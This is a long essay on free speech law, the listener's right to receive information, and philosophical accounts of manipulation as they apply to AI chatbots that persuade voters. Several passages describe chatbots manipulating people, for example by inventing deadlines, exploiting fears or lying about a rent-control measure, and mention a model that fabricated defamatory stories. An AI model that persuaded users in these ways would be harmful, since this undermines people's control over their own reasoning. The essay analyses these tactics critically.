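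In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller had once relied on its customers' rights to challenge a law that stopped young men from buying beer. But that right applies only to speech, and Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The company had likened its characters to those in video games without explaining which similarities mattered. Conway therefore let the main claims go ahead, including a claim that the product's design was defective.

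She didn't rule that chatbot output isn't speech, and she didn't find the company liable for Setzer's death. A trial or an appeal might have produced a clearer answer, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

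As of early December 2026, no court seems to have decided yet whether users have a right to receive a chatbot's answers. A California court has brought together twelve suits alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI to continue, but the dispute was about whether it overlapped too much with state court cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That autumn, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University argued that free speech doesn't shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

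These cases are also poor tests for political persuasion, because they are private lawsuits over deaths and psychological harm. The argument for a right to receive would be much stronger against a law that stopped chatbots from criticising the mayor.

Dobson Santiago wants courts to separate a chatbot's design from the ideas it expresses, so that parents like Garcia can still sue over a dangerous product. He admits this is hard. A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever it communicates, but if a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, the defect is what the chatbot says. Politics raises the same difficulty. A law against training chatbots to change as many votes as possible would target design without mentioning any opinion, but legislators would presumably pass it because they feared the resulting arguments would persuade people,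 and the persuasion principle rules out that reason.

### Design choices as editorial judgment

Companies have another defence, which doesn't depend on their users' rights. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but Justice Kagan's majority opinion held that when platforms apply their own standards to decide which posts to display, and in what order, they "are making expressive choices" that the First Amendment protects.

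A chatbot developer might use this too. The developer decides which questions its system should refuse and how it should handle disputed ones, then trains it accordingly. If those decisions are like a newspaper's editorial policy, a law that dictates them interferes with the developer's own expression. This could be true even if Salib is right that none of the system's individual answers is the developer's speech. The advocacy group TechFreedom, in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), wants this protection to cover training data, alignment objectives and guardrails (the rules and filters that block certain outputs).

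Brown finds the comparison plausible, since training a chatbot to send suicidal users to professional help seems at least as expressive as choosing a moderation policy. But Brown also doubts whether moderation is expressive. On the usual test, conduct is expressive if someone intends it to convey a particular message and the audience would understand that message. Few people who notice an absence of spam take it as a statement from the platform. Justice Barrett raised a different doubt in her Moody concurrence. If a platform's owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts qualify, it is unclear whether any human has made the expressive choice. Conway relied on this passage in Garcia.

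In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) thinks that current doctrine favours AI companies, and regrets it. Mei argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting editors' control over what they publish. A fairness doctrine for chatbots, like the old one for broadcasters, would now probably fail in court, even if most users wanted it.

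Norton notes that courts began protecting commercial advertising largely because consumers benefit from information. Companies later used that protection to attack privacy and disclosure rules meant to help consumers. If companies are the ones who invoke a right to receive AI output in court, they could likewise use it to attack rules that protect listeners.

In *Conversational AI and Human-Centered First Amendment*, Cheong (2026) objects that a company can describe almost any safety feature as editorial discretion, so the scope of its constitutional rights would depend on how it builds its systems. Cheong proposes that courts look instead at the provider's relation to the public it serves. In an earlier talk, summarised in Princeton CITP's *Balancing Free Speech & Safety* (2025), Cheong argued that the Supreme Court has nearly always recognised institutions' speech rights for the sake of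 people such as students, library patrons and consumers.

The 2026 article distinguishes three sorts of institution. Institutions built on a conviction, such as churches, need freedom to promote it. Communities whose members choose one another need freedom to set their own terms. The third sort organises discussion without standing for any particular view, and Cheong puts most chatbot providers in this group. The state could therefore require them to be transparent and to reduce harm without burdening their expression. On this view, the law should protect the user's cognitive freedom, roughly her freedom to think for herself.

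Cheong's approach fits general-purpose chatbots well, since their makers advertise them to people of every political persuasion, but it fits the rent-control example less well. The landlords' association would get more freedom than a company trying to serve everybody because it has a conviction, though the voter may have more reason to worry about the association. A provider could also gain protection by adopting a political mission. "Harm" is vague enough that a hostile council might count a vote against its measure as harm. The approach would still need Sunstein's rule against favouring one viewpoint.

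### Two laws that a right to information might forbid or require

Brown's article compares two imaginary laws. One bans the sale of chatbots that fail safety benchmarks, for example because they give detailed instructions for building weapons, generate dangerous conspiracy theories or encourage self-harm. The other bans the sale of a chatbot unless its developer can show that it has no political bias and that its information on controversial issues reflects a range of viewpoints. Both laws limit what users can read in reply to their questions, though users can still ask anything.

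The European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive information "without interference by public authority". If that means the government should stay out, both laws violate it. But Brown also discusses Rubén Marciel, who bases the right to information on two democratic interests. Citizens have an interest in being well informed themselves, and in other citizens being well informed so that those others don't promote harmful or unjust policies. To protect these interests, a government might have a duty to step in, for instance by obliging private media to present different views fairly. On that interpretation, the right to information could require both laws. The two interpretations correspond to the two readings of listener autonomy, as a bar on interference and as an interest in being able to judge well.

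Brown treats each law as a whole, but the safety law combines rules that need different answers. Scanlon's 1972 principle would let the state restrict weapons instructions, but would not let it suppress a conspiracy theory because people might believe it. Many conspiracy theories are also about the government, so officials deciding which ones to suppress would be judging accusations against themselves.

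The bias law would also be hard to apply. It would presumably prohibit the reply that lists only the facts against rent control, but it might also prohibit the one-sided case that the voter asked for, unless it exempted requests. A public office would have to decide which views belong in a fair range, possibly while the politicians in charge of it were campaigning on the measure. Developers could avoid the legal risk by making their chatbots refuse political questions, much as critics said broadcasters avoided controversy under the fairness doctrine.

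Even a government with a duty to inform its citizens may have better options than a ban. The city could publish a reliable guide to the measure that chatbots can easily use, which would serve both of Marciel's interests without taking anything away from voters. Supporters of the bias law would need to show that steps like this aren't enough.

### What follows for states, developers and persuaders

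A strong right to receive speech mainly restrains the state. Under such a right, the council's ban is wrong even if chatbots have no rights and the company isn't speaking. If Salib is right about American law, the voter might lose in court, but she would still have a moral complaint. She would have a much weaker complaint about a law against libel or weapons instructions. It is less clear how strong her complaint would be about a law against manipulation, although the European Union already bans some manipulative AI systems.

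The same right places few limits on developers. If a company trains its chatbot never to recommend candidates, a voter who wants a recommendation has no right to make the company provide one, just as readers have no right to make a newspaper endorse a candidate. Developers can therefore rule out methods of persuasion that the state couldn't ban. They should still consider what their users need, since a chatbot that won't discuss a ballot measure may leave them less informed.

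When a developer restricts its model because an official has threatened it, users have the same complaint they would have against a law. FIRE, a free speech group that filed a brief in Garcia, describes official pressure on a company over its chatbot's ranking of President Trump, though the pressure never led to a lawsuit. Mchangama, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, recounts how Senator Marsha Blackburn told Google to shut down its Gemma model after it fabricated defamatory stories about her. Google disabled consumer access the next day. Blackburn had a real grievance, but Google's decision also affected people who had never asked Gemma about her.

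The right to receive information offers little guidance on how a persuader should treat a listener. Suppose an AI system's reply to a voter dwells on her and her mother losing their home. The state may not be justified in blocking that reply, but whoever designed it may still have wronged her by frightening her out of thinking clearly. Explaining why requires an account of what persuaders owe the people they address, which a right against government interference doesn't supply.

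## From limits on the state to limits on persuaders

A council that bans arguments against rent control may wrong a voter in the same way as a chatbot designer who frightens her out of thinking clearly. If so, the reason for restraining the council is also a reason for the designer not to frighten her. The law professor David Strauss gave a version of that reason in an article about why governments should not interfere with persuasion.

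### Strauss's persuasion principle

Strauss (1991) argued in *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression* that one rule, the persuasion principle, explains most of American free speech law. It holds that "harmful consequences resulting from the persuasive effects of speech" can't be any part of the case for restricting that speech. Even if chatbots talked voters out of the rent-control measure and some families lost their homes as a result, the council couldn't cite the evictions as a reason to silence the chatbots.

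Strauss bases such a rule on autonomy. He thinks that governments that violate the rule manipulate people by "taking over their thinking processes" (quoted in Wells, 1997, *Reinvigorating Autonomy*). Such a government has chosen a conclusion and arranged what people hear so that they will reach it. People also often defend the rule by saying that suppression is unnecessary because good arguments will answer bad ones, but this is sometimes false, for example when a misleading text reaches tenants on the eve of the vote.

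Strauss's persuasion principle is close to Scanlon's 1972 argument, and it protects speech only where the speech works by persuading. American law lets the government punish someone for urging a crime only if the speech aims at immediate lawbreaking and is likely to produce it. Harvard Political Review's *The Persuasion Principle in Campus Speech* explains that, on Strauss's account, such speech forgoes "the rational processes of deliberation", so it isn't really persuasion. A racial slur can also hurt people without persuading anyone. Strauss still wants tight limits on laws against slurs, because officials could use the offence as a pretext for suppressing a view.

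He doesn't treat the principle as absolute. The state can override it if the consequences of following it are too severe, and he thinks the autonomy rationale can show when that is so without an open-ended weighing of harms and benefits.

### Why lies fall outside it

Lies are a puzzle for the principle because they also cause harm by persuading. Varat (2006), in *Deception and the First Amendment*, rejects the argument that lying is a kind of theft and therefore conduct rather than speech. A liar gets something from the victim only by changing what the victim believes.

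Strauss's answer, as Varat quotes it, is that the liar imposes a form of "mental slavery". The victim loses "control over her own reasoning processes", and her thinking serves "the liar's ends, not the victim's own". Suppose the landlords' association falsely tells the voter that the measure exempts her building. She may reason well from that premise and conclude that a measure that doesn't cover her home isn't worth its side effects, but the association settled the result by supplying the premise. The lie controls her by changing what she thinks would happen, whereas a threat to evict her if she campaigned for the measure would control her by changing what would actually happen to her. Philosophers in Kant's tradition treat coercion and deception as the two basic ways of violating someone's autonomy.

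The phrase about the liar's ends could mislead, because honest persuaders have ends too. The association wants the measure to fail whether it lies or cites a careful study. But if it cites a study, the voter can examine the study and decide that it doesn't support a "no" vote. So losing control of her reasoning seems to matter more in this account than whose purposes the message serves.

Varat finds the explanation powerful but "perhaps not airtight". Personal charm, or the persistence of a used car salesman, can also steer a listener's reasoning. And if the government could intervene whenever a speaker had too much power over a listener, little would remain of the persuasion principle. Varat also thinks the explanation fits fraud better than political lies. A fraudster targets one person, who then hands over something valuable, while a lie about a public question usually goes to a wide audience,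 some of whom will answer it. A chatbot's lie about rent control falls somewhere in between, because it concerns a public question but the voter reads it in a private conversation, where no opponent can see it and reply.

### What the principle leaves out

Strauss admits that the persuasion principle has a libertarian bias. It addresses wrongs by the government but systematically neglects comparable wrongs by private parties. The council might suppress a study showing that rent caps reduce repairs, for fear that voters will believe it. The association's chatbot might tell the voter that no study shows that caps keep older tenants in their homes, when one does. In both cases she votes without a piece of evidence because somebody wanted to control her conclusion, but only the council has violated the principle.

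This gap exists because the rule limits only the reasons a government may give for restricting speech. The rationale for the rule also applies to companies. If censorship is wrong because it takes over people's thinking, a company can do something wrong for the same reason.

Wells makes the private duty part of free speech theory. Drawing on Kant, she treats autonomy as a capacity that everyone has and must respect in others. She therefore argues that the state may regulate speech that attempts "to override the thought processes of other individuals". She finds support in the US Supreme Court's weaker protection of incitement, libel and insults likely to start a fight. But she says that coercive speech is hard to identify, and that the state must never call speech coercive because it dislikes the idea. She also acknowledges that she is extending Kant, who clearly opposed censorship but said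 less about coercive speech between citizens.

Someone could accept the duty she describes while doubting that officials should enforce it.

### The argument for limits on AI

The case for limits on AI persuasion can now be put as follows.

1. Persuasion is valuable to listeners because it works through their own judgement.
2. Some ways of changing people's minds don't work through their judgement.
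3. An AI system has no interest in expressing itself that could weigh against the listener's interest.
4. So an AI system should refrain from changing people's minds in those ways.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, since a campaign jingle may lack the value of an argument without wronging anyone who hears it. The argument also needs the premise that changing someone's mind by bypassing her judgement wrongs her unless there is a good enough reason to do so. Strauss's account of lying supports this premise for lies. Whether his account also supports it for fear, flattery and pressure depends on how closely they resemble lies.

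The claim about judgement seems right about the main reason persuasion matters to listeners, but they want other things as well. A voter may go to hear an evicted tenant speak to learn what eviction is like, even if the speech contains no argument. Influence that works through judgement is also not necessarily harmless. In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) describe a clear case of rational persuasion, in which one person deliberately changes another's attitude only by giving reasons, and succeeds because the other person recognises those reasons. They argue that even this can share the features that make manipulation or paternalism wrong.

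Some influence clearly bypasses judgement. Mitchell and Douglas imagine a video that contains pictures of smoke-damaged lungs, each shown for a fraction of a second. The pictures give viewers a good reason to stop smoking but no chance to consider it. A text-based chatbot can't do this, but it can lie, invent a deadline or make a remote danger seem close. Lies are the clearest case, but it is much less clear whether charm and persistence bypass judgement, so how far the argument applies in practice depends on what separates rational persuasion from manipulation.

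The claim that an AI system has no interest in expressing itself is what makes this an argument about AI in particular. Suppose a neighbour cries while telling the voter about her own eviction. The story might affect the voter more than the evidence about rent control warrants, but asking the neighbour to hide her feelings would deprive her of something important. A chatbot that leaves out an equally harrowing story gives up nothing comparable, because nobody evicted it. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar contrast from Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. Chatbots aren't proper participants in a discussion on this view, because they adapt to what users write without reflecting on the norms they follow. They can still affect the users' own ability to take part. (If AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, the contrast would be weaker.)

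An example in Kendrick (2014) shows that speech isn't necessarily open to restriction just because the speaker has no protected interest in it. A citizen at a rally says that a candidate has been cited for domestic disturbances. He means to tell a damaging lie, but the statement happens to be true. He may have lost his claim to be free from interference, but the audience still has a claim to hear a true statement about the candidate. So even if a chatbot has no speaker's interest, a limit on it needs to be compatible with the voter's interest in getting arguments and information.

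Kendrick also thinks that people forfeit their claim as speakers when they intend to cause harm through speech. If so, a human liar who means to harm the voter can no more appeal to an expressive interest than a chatbot can, and both should refrain. The difference between people and machines matters mainly in borderline cases, such as the sincere but overwhelming neighbour, where it gives some reason to hold an AI system to a stricter standard.

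### When a campaign or a user is the speaker

The people behind some chatbots do have something to express, such as the campaigns that use them to text voters and the covert influence operations that reportedly use them too (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The landlords' association could say that its chatbot is a mouthpiece, so limiting the chatbot limits the association.

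This objection shows that there is sometimes an expressive interest on the other side. But an interest in stating a view doesn't include an interest in lying to promote it, and a human canvasser who lied to the voter would wrong her too. The association can claim for its chatbot at most the freedom an honest canvasser would have.

Even that may be too generous when the chatbot improvises. Peters argues in *Machine Manipulation* that social media companies give up control when they let AI choose what each user sees, and that those choices therefore deserve less legal protection. Something similar may hold for campaigns. The association can fairly call a paragraph about repairs its own view if it approved that paragraph. But if the chatbot learns that the voter is worried about her mother and makes up a new appeal in response, the appeal expresses a thought that nobody at the association has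 had.

The objection is stronger when the user is the speaker. Suppose the voter has decided to vote "no" and asks a chatbot to help her write a passionate letter to the local newspaper. She edits the draft and signs it. Limits meant to protect her from the chatbot would now restrict what she can say to other people. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) guards against this by scoring a response to a request for a one-sided argument 0 out of 2 if it refuses, argues for the other side, or hedges and moralises so much that no clear answer is left. Its scoring scheme also counts appeals to hope and fear as part of what makes an argument persuasive. The voter's readers could still fairly complain about lies in her letter, but not just because a chatbot helped make it moving.

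### Whether a rule for governments can bind anyone else

Governments have police forces, can silence everybody at once, and have a stake in what voters believe about them. Private persuaders usually lack these powers, so a theory of what governments may do might not cover them. A newspaper that rejects a letter because readers might find it convincing doesn't violate the persuasion principle. The Harvard Political Review article, which applies the principle to campus speakers, notes that almost nobody wants social life to be as tolerant of speech as the law must be.

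The reply is that the argument for limits on AI extends Strauss's reason for his rule, rather than the rule itself, to private parties. His reason is people's control over their own reasoning, which private persuaders can damage too. But this reply works only for theories that contain such a reason. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Distrust, Negative First Amendment Theory, and the Regulation of Lies* discusses "negative theory", which protects speech out of distrust of the government, even when the speech itself seems worthless. Negative theory alone implies nothing about how a chatbot should treat a voter. The same is true of Scanlon's later defence of political speech, insofar as it depends on how officials tend to behave.

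Such a person could still think that lying to the voter is wrong, as most people do without any theory of free speech. This suggests that the theory isn't needed to establish the duty not to lie, though it may be more useful for showing where such a duty should stop. A designer who wants to avoid manipulating people might be tempted to remove arguments just because they change many minds, and the listener's interest in judging for herself is a strong reason not to.

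### Whether the limits are paternalistic

The most awkward objection for a theory based on listener autonomy is that limits meant to benefit the listener treat her as unable to look after herself. Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025) quotes a complaint that heavy restrictions on chatbot output harm "the diversity of perspective I can obtain".

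Chauvin (2025), in *Foreign Influence and the Immorality of Censorship*, gives a moral version of this complaint. Opponents of censoring foreign propaganda usually argue that the propaganda hardly changes anyone's mind. Chauvin agrees, but thinks they should also object that censorship disrespects people's dignity and autonomy, including when private companies do the censoring. This moral objection matters for AI because the argument from ineffectiveness fails when the persuasion works.

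A court case about a ballot measure shows how far the objection can go. Washington State alleged that opponents of a 1991 initiative on assisted dying had distributed statements that knowingly or recklessly misdescribed its safeguards. A state commission sought fines under a law against false political advertising. Varat recounts that the state's supreme court held the law unconstitutional in 1998 by five votes to four. Three of the justices called it "patronizing and paternalistic" for the state to claim a right to shield voters from campaign falsehoods, especially when voters could check the claims against the initiative's text.

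In these cases, a third party comes between a speaker and a willing audience. A developer that stops its own chatbot from lying or inventing deadlines is instead deciding how to treat the people it addresses. Similarly, a doctor isn't being paternalistic when he declines to frighten a patient into surgery, but he would be if he frightened her, because he would be deciding what she should choose and getting her to choose it.

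The reply works only if the limits concern methods. If a developer removed the argument about repairs because it thought tenants would give that argument too much weight, it would have the same motive as the council. One check is whether the voter can still get every fact and argument she could have got before. A chatbot that won't stage a scene with an eviction notice on the door can still tell her how often landlords sell up after a rent cap, and how that could affect her mother.

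Warnings are a milder option because they don't restrict speech. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 participants. Each participant talked about politics with a chatbot instructed to change their mind, and some first read a short, general warning that AI can be used to persuade. The warning gave people some protection, but because it was general, it may have made them more resistant to good arguments as well as to tricks. Whoever designed the tricks is also still responsible for them, even if users were warned.

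### Whether real listeners reason this way

All of this assumes a listener who examines reasons and then accepts or rejects them. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, assumes instead that people keep their political beliefs largely for personal reasons that have little to do with evidence. Marshall argues that political persuasion is disrespectful on the face of it because a persuader can only ignore those reasons, which is insensitive, raise them openly or work on them indirectly. If hardly anyone's politics rest on evidence, a rule against bypassing people's judgement might either condemn nearly all political persuasion or protect a kind of judgement that hardly anyone uses in politics.

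There is some evidence that the substance of what a chatbot says matters to people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that long conversations full of information shifted political attitudes the most. But participants may not have weighed the information, since a large number of facts can impress people who check none of them. It is also unclear whether people would put up with such demanding conversations outside a survey.

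A better reply is that listener autonomy doesn't require people to reason well. A juror who usually decides on a hunch still has a serious complaint if someone shows her forged evidence. Likewise, the voter may oppose rent control mostly because her father was a landlord, but she still has the authority to decide, and a chatbot that notices and exploits this loyalty makes her reasoning worse than it would otherwise have been. The limit only has to rule out exploiting people's weaknesses, which it can do while people still have them. Marshall's argument still counts against a very demanding limit that would let persuaders appeal only to evidence.

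### What remains as a duty, a design standard and a law

The moral duty falls on people who build, deploy or persuade with chatbots, since it is doubtful that chatbots themselves can have duties. These people should not set up a chatbot to change voters' minds by lying or by other means that similarly take over a person's reasoning. A stronger reason can override the duty, but the outcome of a vote on rent control will hardly ever be one. Human canvassers have this duty too. The fact that a chatbot has nothing to express makes the duty only marginally stricter.

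A design standard can go further than the duty, because a developer can tell its chatbot to avoid doubtful methods before anyone has proved that they wrong the listener. One such method is dwelling on an eviction without saying how likely it is. Avoiding these methods loses little as long as the voter can still get the arguments and people can still use the chatbot to write in their own names. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the measure at all doesn't meet this standard.

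The law can enforce much less. American law punishes fraud and defamation, but Varat doubts that the First Amendment would allow a government commission to police lies in political debate generally. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours, a decision the Knight First Amendment Institute essay attributes to distrust of the government's power to regulate. A general ban on manipulative political argument would be even harder to defend, because officials with a stake in the vote would have to decide which appeals were manipulative. Peters's proposal to give AI editing less protection would make such laws easier to uphold in court, but it wouldn't make the officials more impartial. Requiring the landlords' association to put its name on its chatbot would leave officials with the much simpler task of determining who paid for it.

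## What separates rational persuasion from manipulation

A developer that wants its chatbot to leave voters in charge of their own reasoning needs to know which replies fail to do so. Lies clearly fail, but the reply that dwells on a landlord selling up and a notice on the door may contain no lie. Whether it manipulates the voter depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. Robert Noggle and Shlomo Cohen each published a book-length account in 2025, and the Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled an issue for September 2026 with four articles by the two of them. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points out that the word's meaning also varies by field. In politics it may mean tricking voters, while in law it may mean inducing people to do something they didn't originally intend, which would cover many honest arguments.

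Rational persuasion is easier to define than manipulation. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, adopts Mitchell and Douglas's account, which requires the persuader to change the listener's mind deliberately, and only through reasons the listener recognises. A neighbour who talks a voter out of supporting a rent cap by showing her a study about neglected repairs meets these conditions.

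It would be convenient if everything else were manipulation, apart from open threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* raises this possibility as a question, and the answer is presumably no, because a friend's infectious good mood is neither an argument nor a threat and usually manipulates nobody. The rival accounts disagree about what marks manipulation off from this harmless influence. Four cases from the literature bring out the disagreements:

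- The guilt trip. Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He makes no secret of what he is doing, and he thinks she ought to feel guilty. She cancels. (Anne Barnhill invented this case.)
- The calorie articles. A man plans to spend the evening drinking, though he agrees that he shouldn't. His friends know he worries about his weight, so they post true articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them, without telling him why. He stays sober.
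- The farm film. A film shows what happens to animals in factory farms, with very little narration. Viewers are horrified and change their minds about factory farming.
- The cynical candidate. A politician gives voters rational arguments, but only because she reckons that arguments are the most effective way to win. She doesn't care whether they are true.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator changes someone's beliefs, desires, emotions, habits or behaviour without her conscious awareness, or in a way that prevents that awareness by upsetting assumptions people can usually rely on. He must intend the influence to stay hidden, and he typically exploits a weakness in how she makes decisions, such as a private fear or a common mental shortcut.

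This account works best for cases where the same message is innocent from one source and manipulative from another. Susser and colleagues discuss the frightening pictures on cigarette packets. Smokers can easily guess why the pictures are there and roughly how they work, so the influence is open even though it relies on fear and disgust. But if it turned out that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the same pictures, hoping to drive people from smoking to drinking, the public would rightly feel manipulated. The calorie articles also count as manipulation on this account, even though they are true and the man ends up doing what he thinks he should. If he discovered the plan, he would realise that somebody else's reasons had been guiding his choices.

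The guilt trip is the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Janice knows exactly what her father is doing when he guilt-trips her, and many people would still say he manipulated her. Susser and colleagues reply that he coerced her if she couldn't resist, and that otherwise she made her own decision, though for a bad reason. In a shorter article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that people who openly guilt-trip others have usually tried to hide it and failed.

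Neither reply is very convincing. Janice's father didn't take away any of her options, so calling what he did coercion is odd. And getting someone to act on a bad reason by playing on their feelings is much of what people ordinarily mean by manipulation. Greenspan, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, describes a colleague who gets your approval for things by catching you just before a class, visibly agitated. You eventually recognize the tactic, but his agitation still affects you. Greenspan thinks the colleague has violated your autonomy even if you manage to discount the feeling, because he has introduced a distraction into your thinking. Similarly, a voter who knows that campaign bots invent deadlines may still feel rushed by a bot's deadline.

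Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects on more theoretical grounds that the hidden-influence account makes too much depend on the victim. Suppose a car salesman tries to exploit a buyer's pride by asking what his colleagues will think when they see him in that car, and the buyer notices the tactic. On the hidden-influence account, the salesman has not manipulated him. Klenk thinks this suggests that people who fail to notice may have let themselves down, and that the remedy for manipulation is to educate the public instead of restraining the salesman.

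### Faulty mental states

According to Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), to manipulate someone is to try to get her to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an irrational desire, or an emotion that is inappropriate or too strong. Noggle has since developed this into the Mistake Account, which treats manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake, according to the publisher's description of his *Manipulation*.

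The account deals well with Iago, who makes Othello jealous though his wife has done nothing wrong. It explains why this is manipulation even where Iago avoids outright lies, since the jealousy itself is the mistake. It also gives a sensible answer about the farm film, which introduces no mistake if conditions in the farms are as bad as they look, because horror is then the right response.

The calorie articles are a counterexample of the opposite kind. Susser and colleagues insist that the friends manipulated the man, but his new beliefs were true and his worry about his weight was his own. Whether this refutes Noggle depends on how bad the friends' behaviour seems. They were sneaky, but the man got relevant information and drew a sensible conclusion. If that is manipulation, it is mild, and a theory of listener autonomy could probably leave it out.

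It also matters whose standards decide what counts as a fault. Noggle's original version used the manipulator's own. But Janice's father sincerely believes that she ought to feel extremely guilty, so by his standards her guilt isn't faulty and he hasn't manipulated her. This would excuse anyone who is self-righteous enough. Barnhill therefore replaced the manipulator's standards with objective ones tied to the target's own interests. Noggle points out that the manipulator's standards are also hard to apply when dozens of people work on one campaign advert and disagree about whether its reasons are any good. The problem is worse for a chatbot's reply, because the people who wrote its training data, the developer and the landlords' association all had some part in it, and perhaps none of them considered the sentence that frightened the voter.

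### Indifference to reasons

The cynical candidate, who says whatever polls best, is a problem for both accounts. Everyone knows that politicians want votes, so her aim isn't hidden, and if her arguments are sound, her listeners end up with well-founded beliefs. Moti Gorin, who invented the case, thinks she may still be manipulating them. On his account, manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons. The candidate would have said something else if it had polled better, so her listeners heard good arguments largely by luck.

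Klenk developed a related account, which he first called carelessness. Someone acts manipulatively if and only if he meets two conditions:

1. He aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. He disregards whether that method reveals to her whatever reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, renamed the account "indifference" because a manipulator may plan every detail and so need not be careless in the everyday sense. Whether someone is manipulating depends on why they chose their method. A parent who invents a game to get a small child into bed may care a great deal about the child's reasons for sleeping, but he doesn't choose the game to reveal those reasons, so on Klenk's account he is manipulating the child.

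The account's strongest example is a recommender system such as YouTube's. Its designers may not want anyone to see extremist videos, but the system picks whatever video will keep people watching, regardless of whether it shows them a good reason to watch.

Klenk admits that his definition covers much of ordinary life, including most selling. He accepts this because he doesn't assume that manipulation is always wrong. But a developer can't simply tell its chatbot to avoid manipulation in Klenk's sense, because the developer would still have to know which kinds are objectionable. Klenk also counts the guilt trip as manipulation, but that case is less clear than he suggests. The parents' distress is a genuine consideration for Janice, and her father may have brought it up so that she would take it into account. Little in the story shows why he chose this method.

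It is doubtful that the cynical candidate wrongs her listeners. They heard arguments they could examine and reject, which seems to be what a listener's authority over her own beliefs requires. Her indifference does give them reason to distrust what she says next, because she will switch to scare stories as soon as those work better. So her indifference may be more useful as a warning about a persuader than as a test of any particular message.

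### Sunstein's account

Under Cass Sunstein's earlier definition, words or actions are manipulative when they fail to "sufficiently engage" people's ability to think a choice over for themselves. The quote is from an abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *fifty shades of manipulation*. The definition applies most naturally to consumer contracts. For example, a company that buries an automatic renewal in the fine print gives its customers no real chance to consider it.

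The difficulty is the word "sufficiently". Susser and colleagues note that Sunstein thinks it could be right to manipulate a kidnapper to free a hostage. But if that is right, the kidnapper's deliberation presumably got as much engagement as it deserved, so the definition implies that nobody manipulated him. Some innocent influences also engage hardly any deliberation. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) uses Sunstein's example of a passenger who warns a driver about an obstacle. If she shouts and he brakes before he has time to think, she has still helped him.

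In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, a summary of his book *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein gives a new definition of manipulation as "trickery that prevents people from exercising their capacity for deliberation". It might stir up emotions, hide crucial information or bury key terms in the fine print. By this definition, the passenger isn't manipulating the driver, because no trick is involved, but for the same reason Janice's father doesn't seem to be manipulating her either. Sunstein may not want that second result, because the summary of the book's *Epilogue* (2025) says only that some of the worse cases involve trickery, meaning covert or hidden influence. If the milder cases don't involve trickery, they again raise something like the old question of how much deliberation is enough.

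### Emotion in political argument

An appeal to feeling isn't necessarily manipulative, but recent work on AI often comes close to treating all such appeals as suspect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, a 2026 paper about exposing manipulative tactics in language models, says that manipulation often uses emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to get past deliberate scrutiny, and gives emotional framing as an example of influence that needn't depend on the merits of an argument.

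A view that simply equated manipulation with emotional influence would condemn the farm film, so the "often" in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* matters. McKenna argues that the film gives viewers moral reasons without stating them, and that stating them might distract from the pictures. Someone who changes her mind after seeing it responds no less rationally than someone who reads the same reasons set out as premises and a conclusion. McKenna therefore holds that a method can produce a rational change of mind even if it isn't rational persuasion.

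Noggle finds it implausible that Churchill's wartime speeches were manipulative because they stirred people's emotions. The Daisy advert of 1964 is more troubling. It showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and insinuated that Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was likely to start a nuclear war. If the difference between persuasion and manipulation is whether the fear fits the facts, then judging the advert requires knowing how dangerous Goldwater was, which is what voters were trying to decide. Anyone who applies an account based on faulty emotions therefore has to take a position on some of the questions that divide the parties.

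Political scientist Keith Dowding's test avoids this by looking at the speaker. As Noggle explains it, an appeal to emotion isn't manipulative if the speaker feels the emotion too and the same thing caused it in both speaker and listener. A politician fails the test if he fears immigration because immigrants might vote for his opponents, but gets voters to fear it by talking about crime.

A chatbot that has no fears can't share a listener's fear, so its appeals to fear would always fail Dowding's test, even when they accurately describe a real danger. But failing doesn't show that an appeal is manipulative, because the test is only meant to guarantee that appeals that pass are innocent. A chatbot's appeal therefore has to be judged by whether the fear it evokes suits the evidence.

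### Deception, coercion and nudging

Susser and colleagues treat nearly all deception as manipulation, because it gives a person false beliefs about her options, so she doesn't understand what is influencing her. They think people can also manipulate without saying anything false, and give the example of a man who wins an argument with his partner by quietly mentioning something she still feels guilty about.

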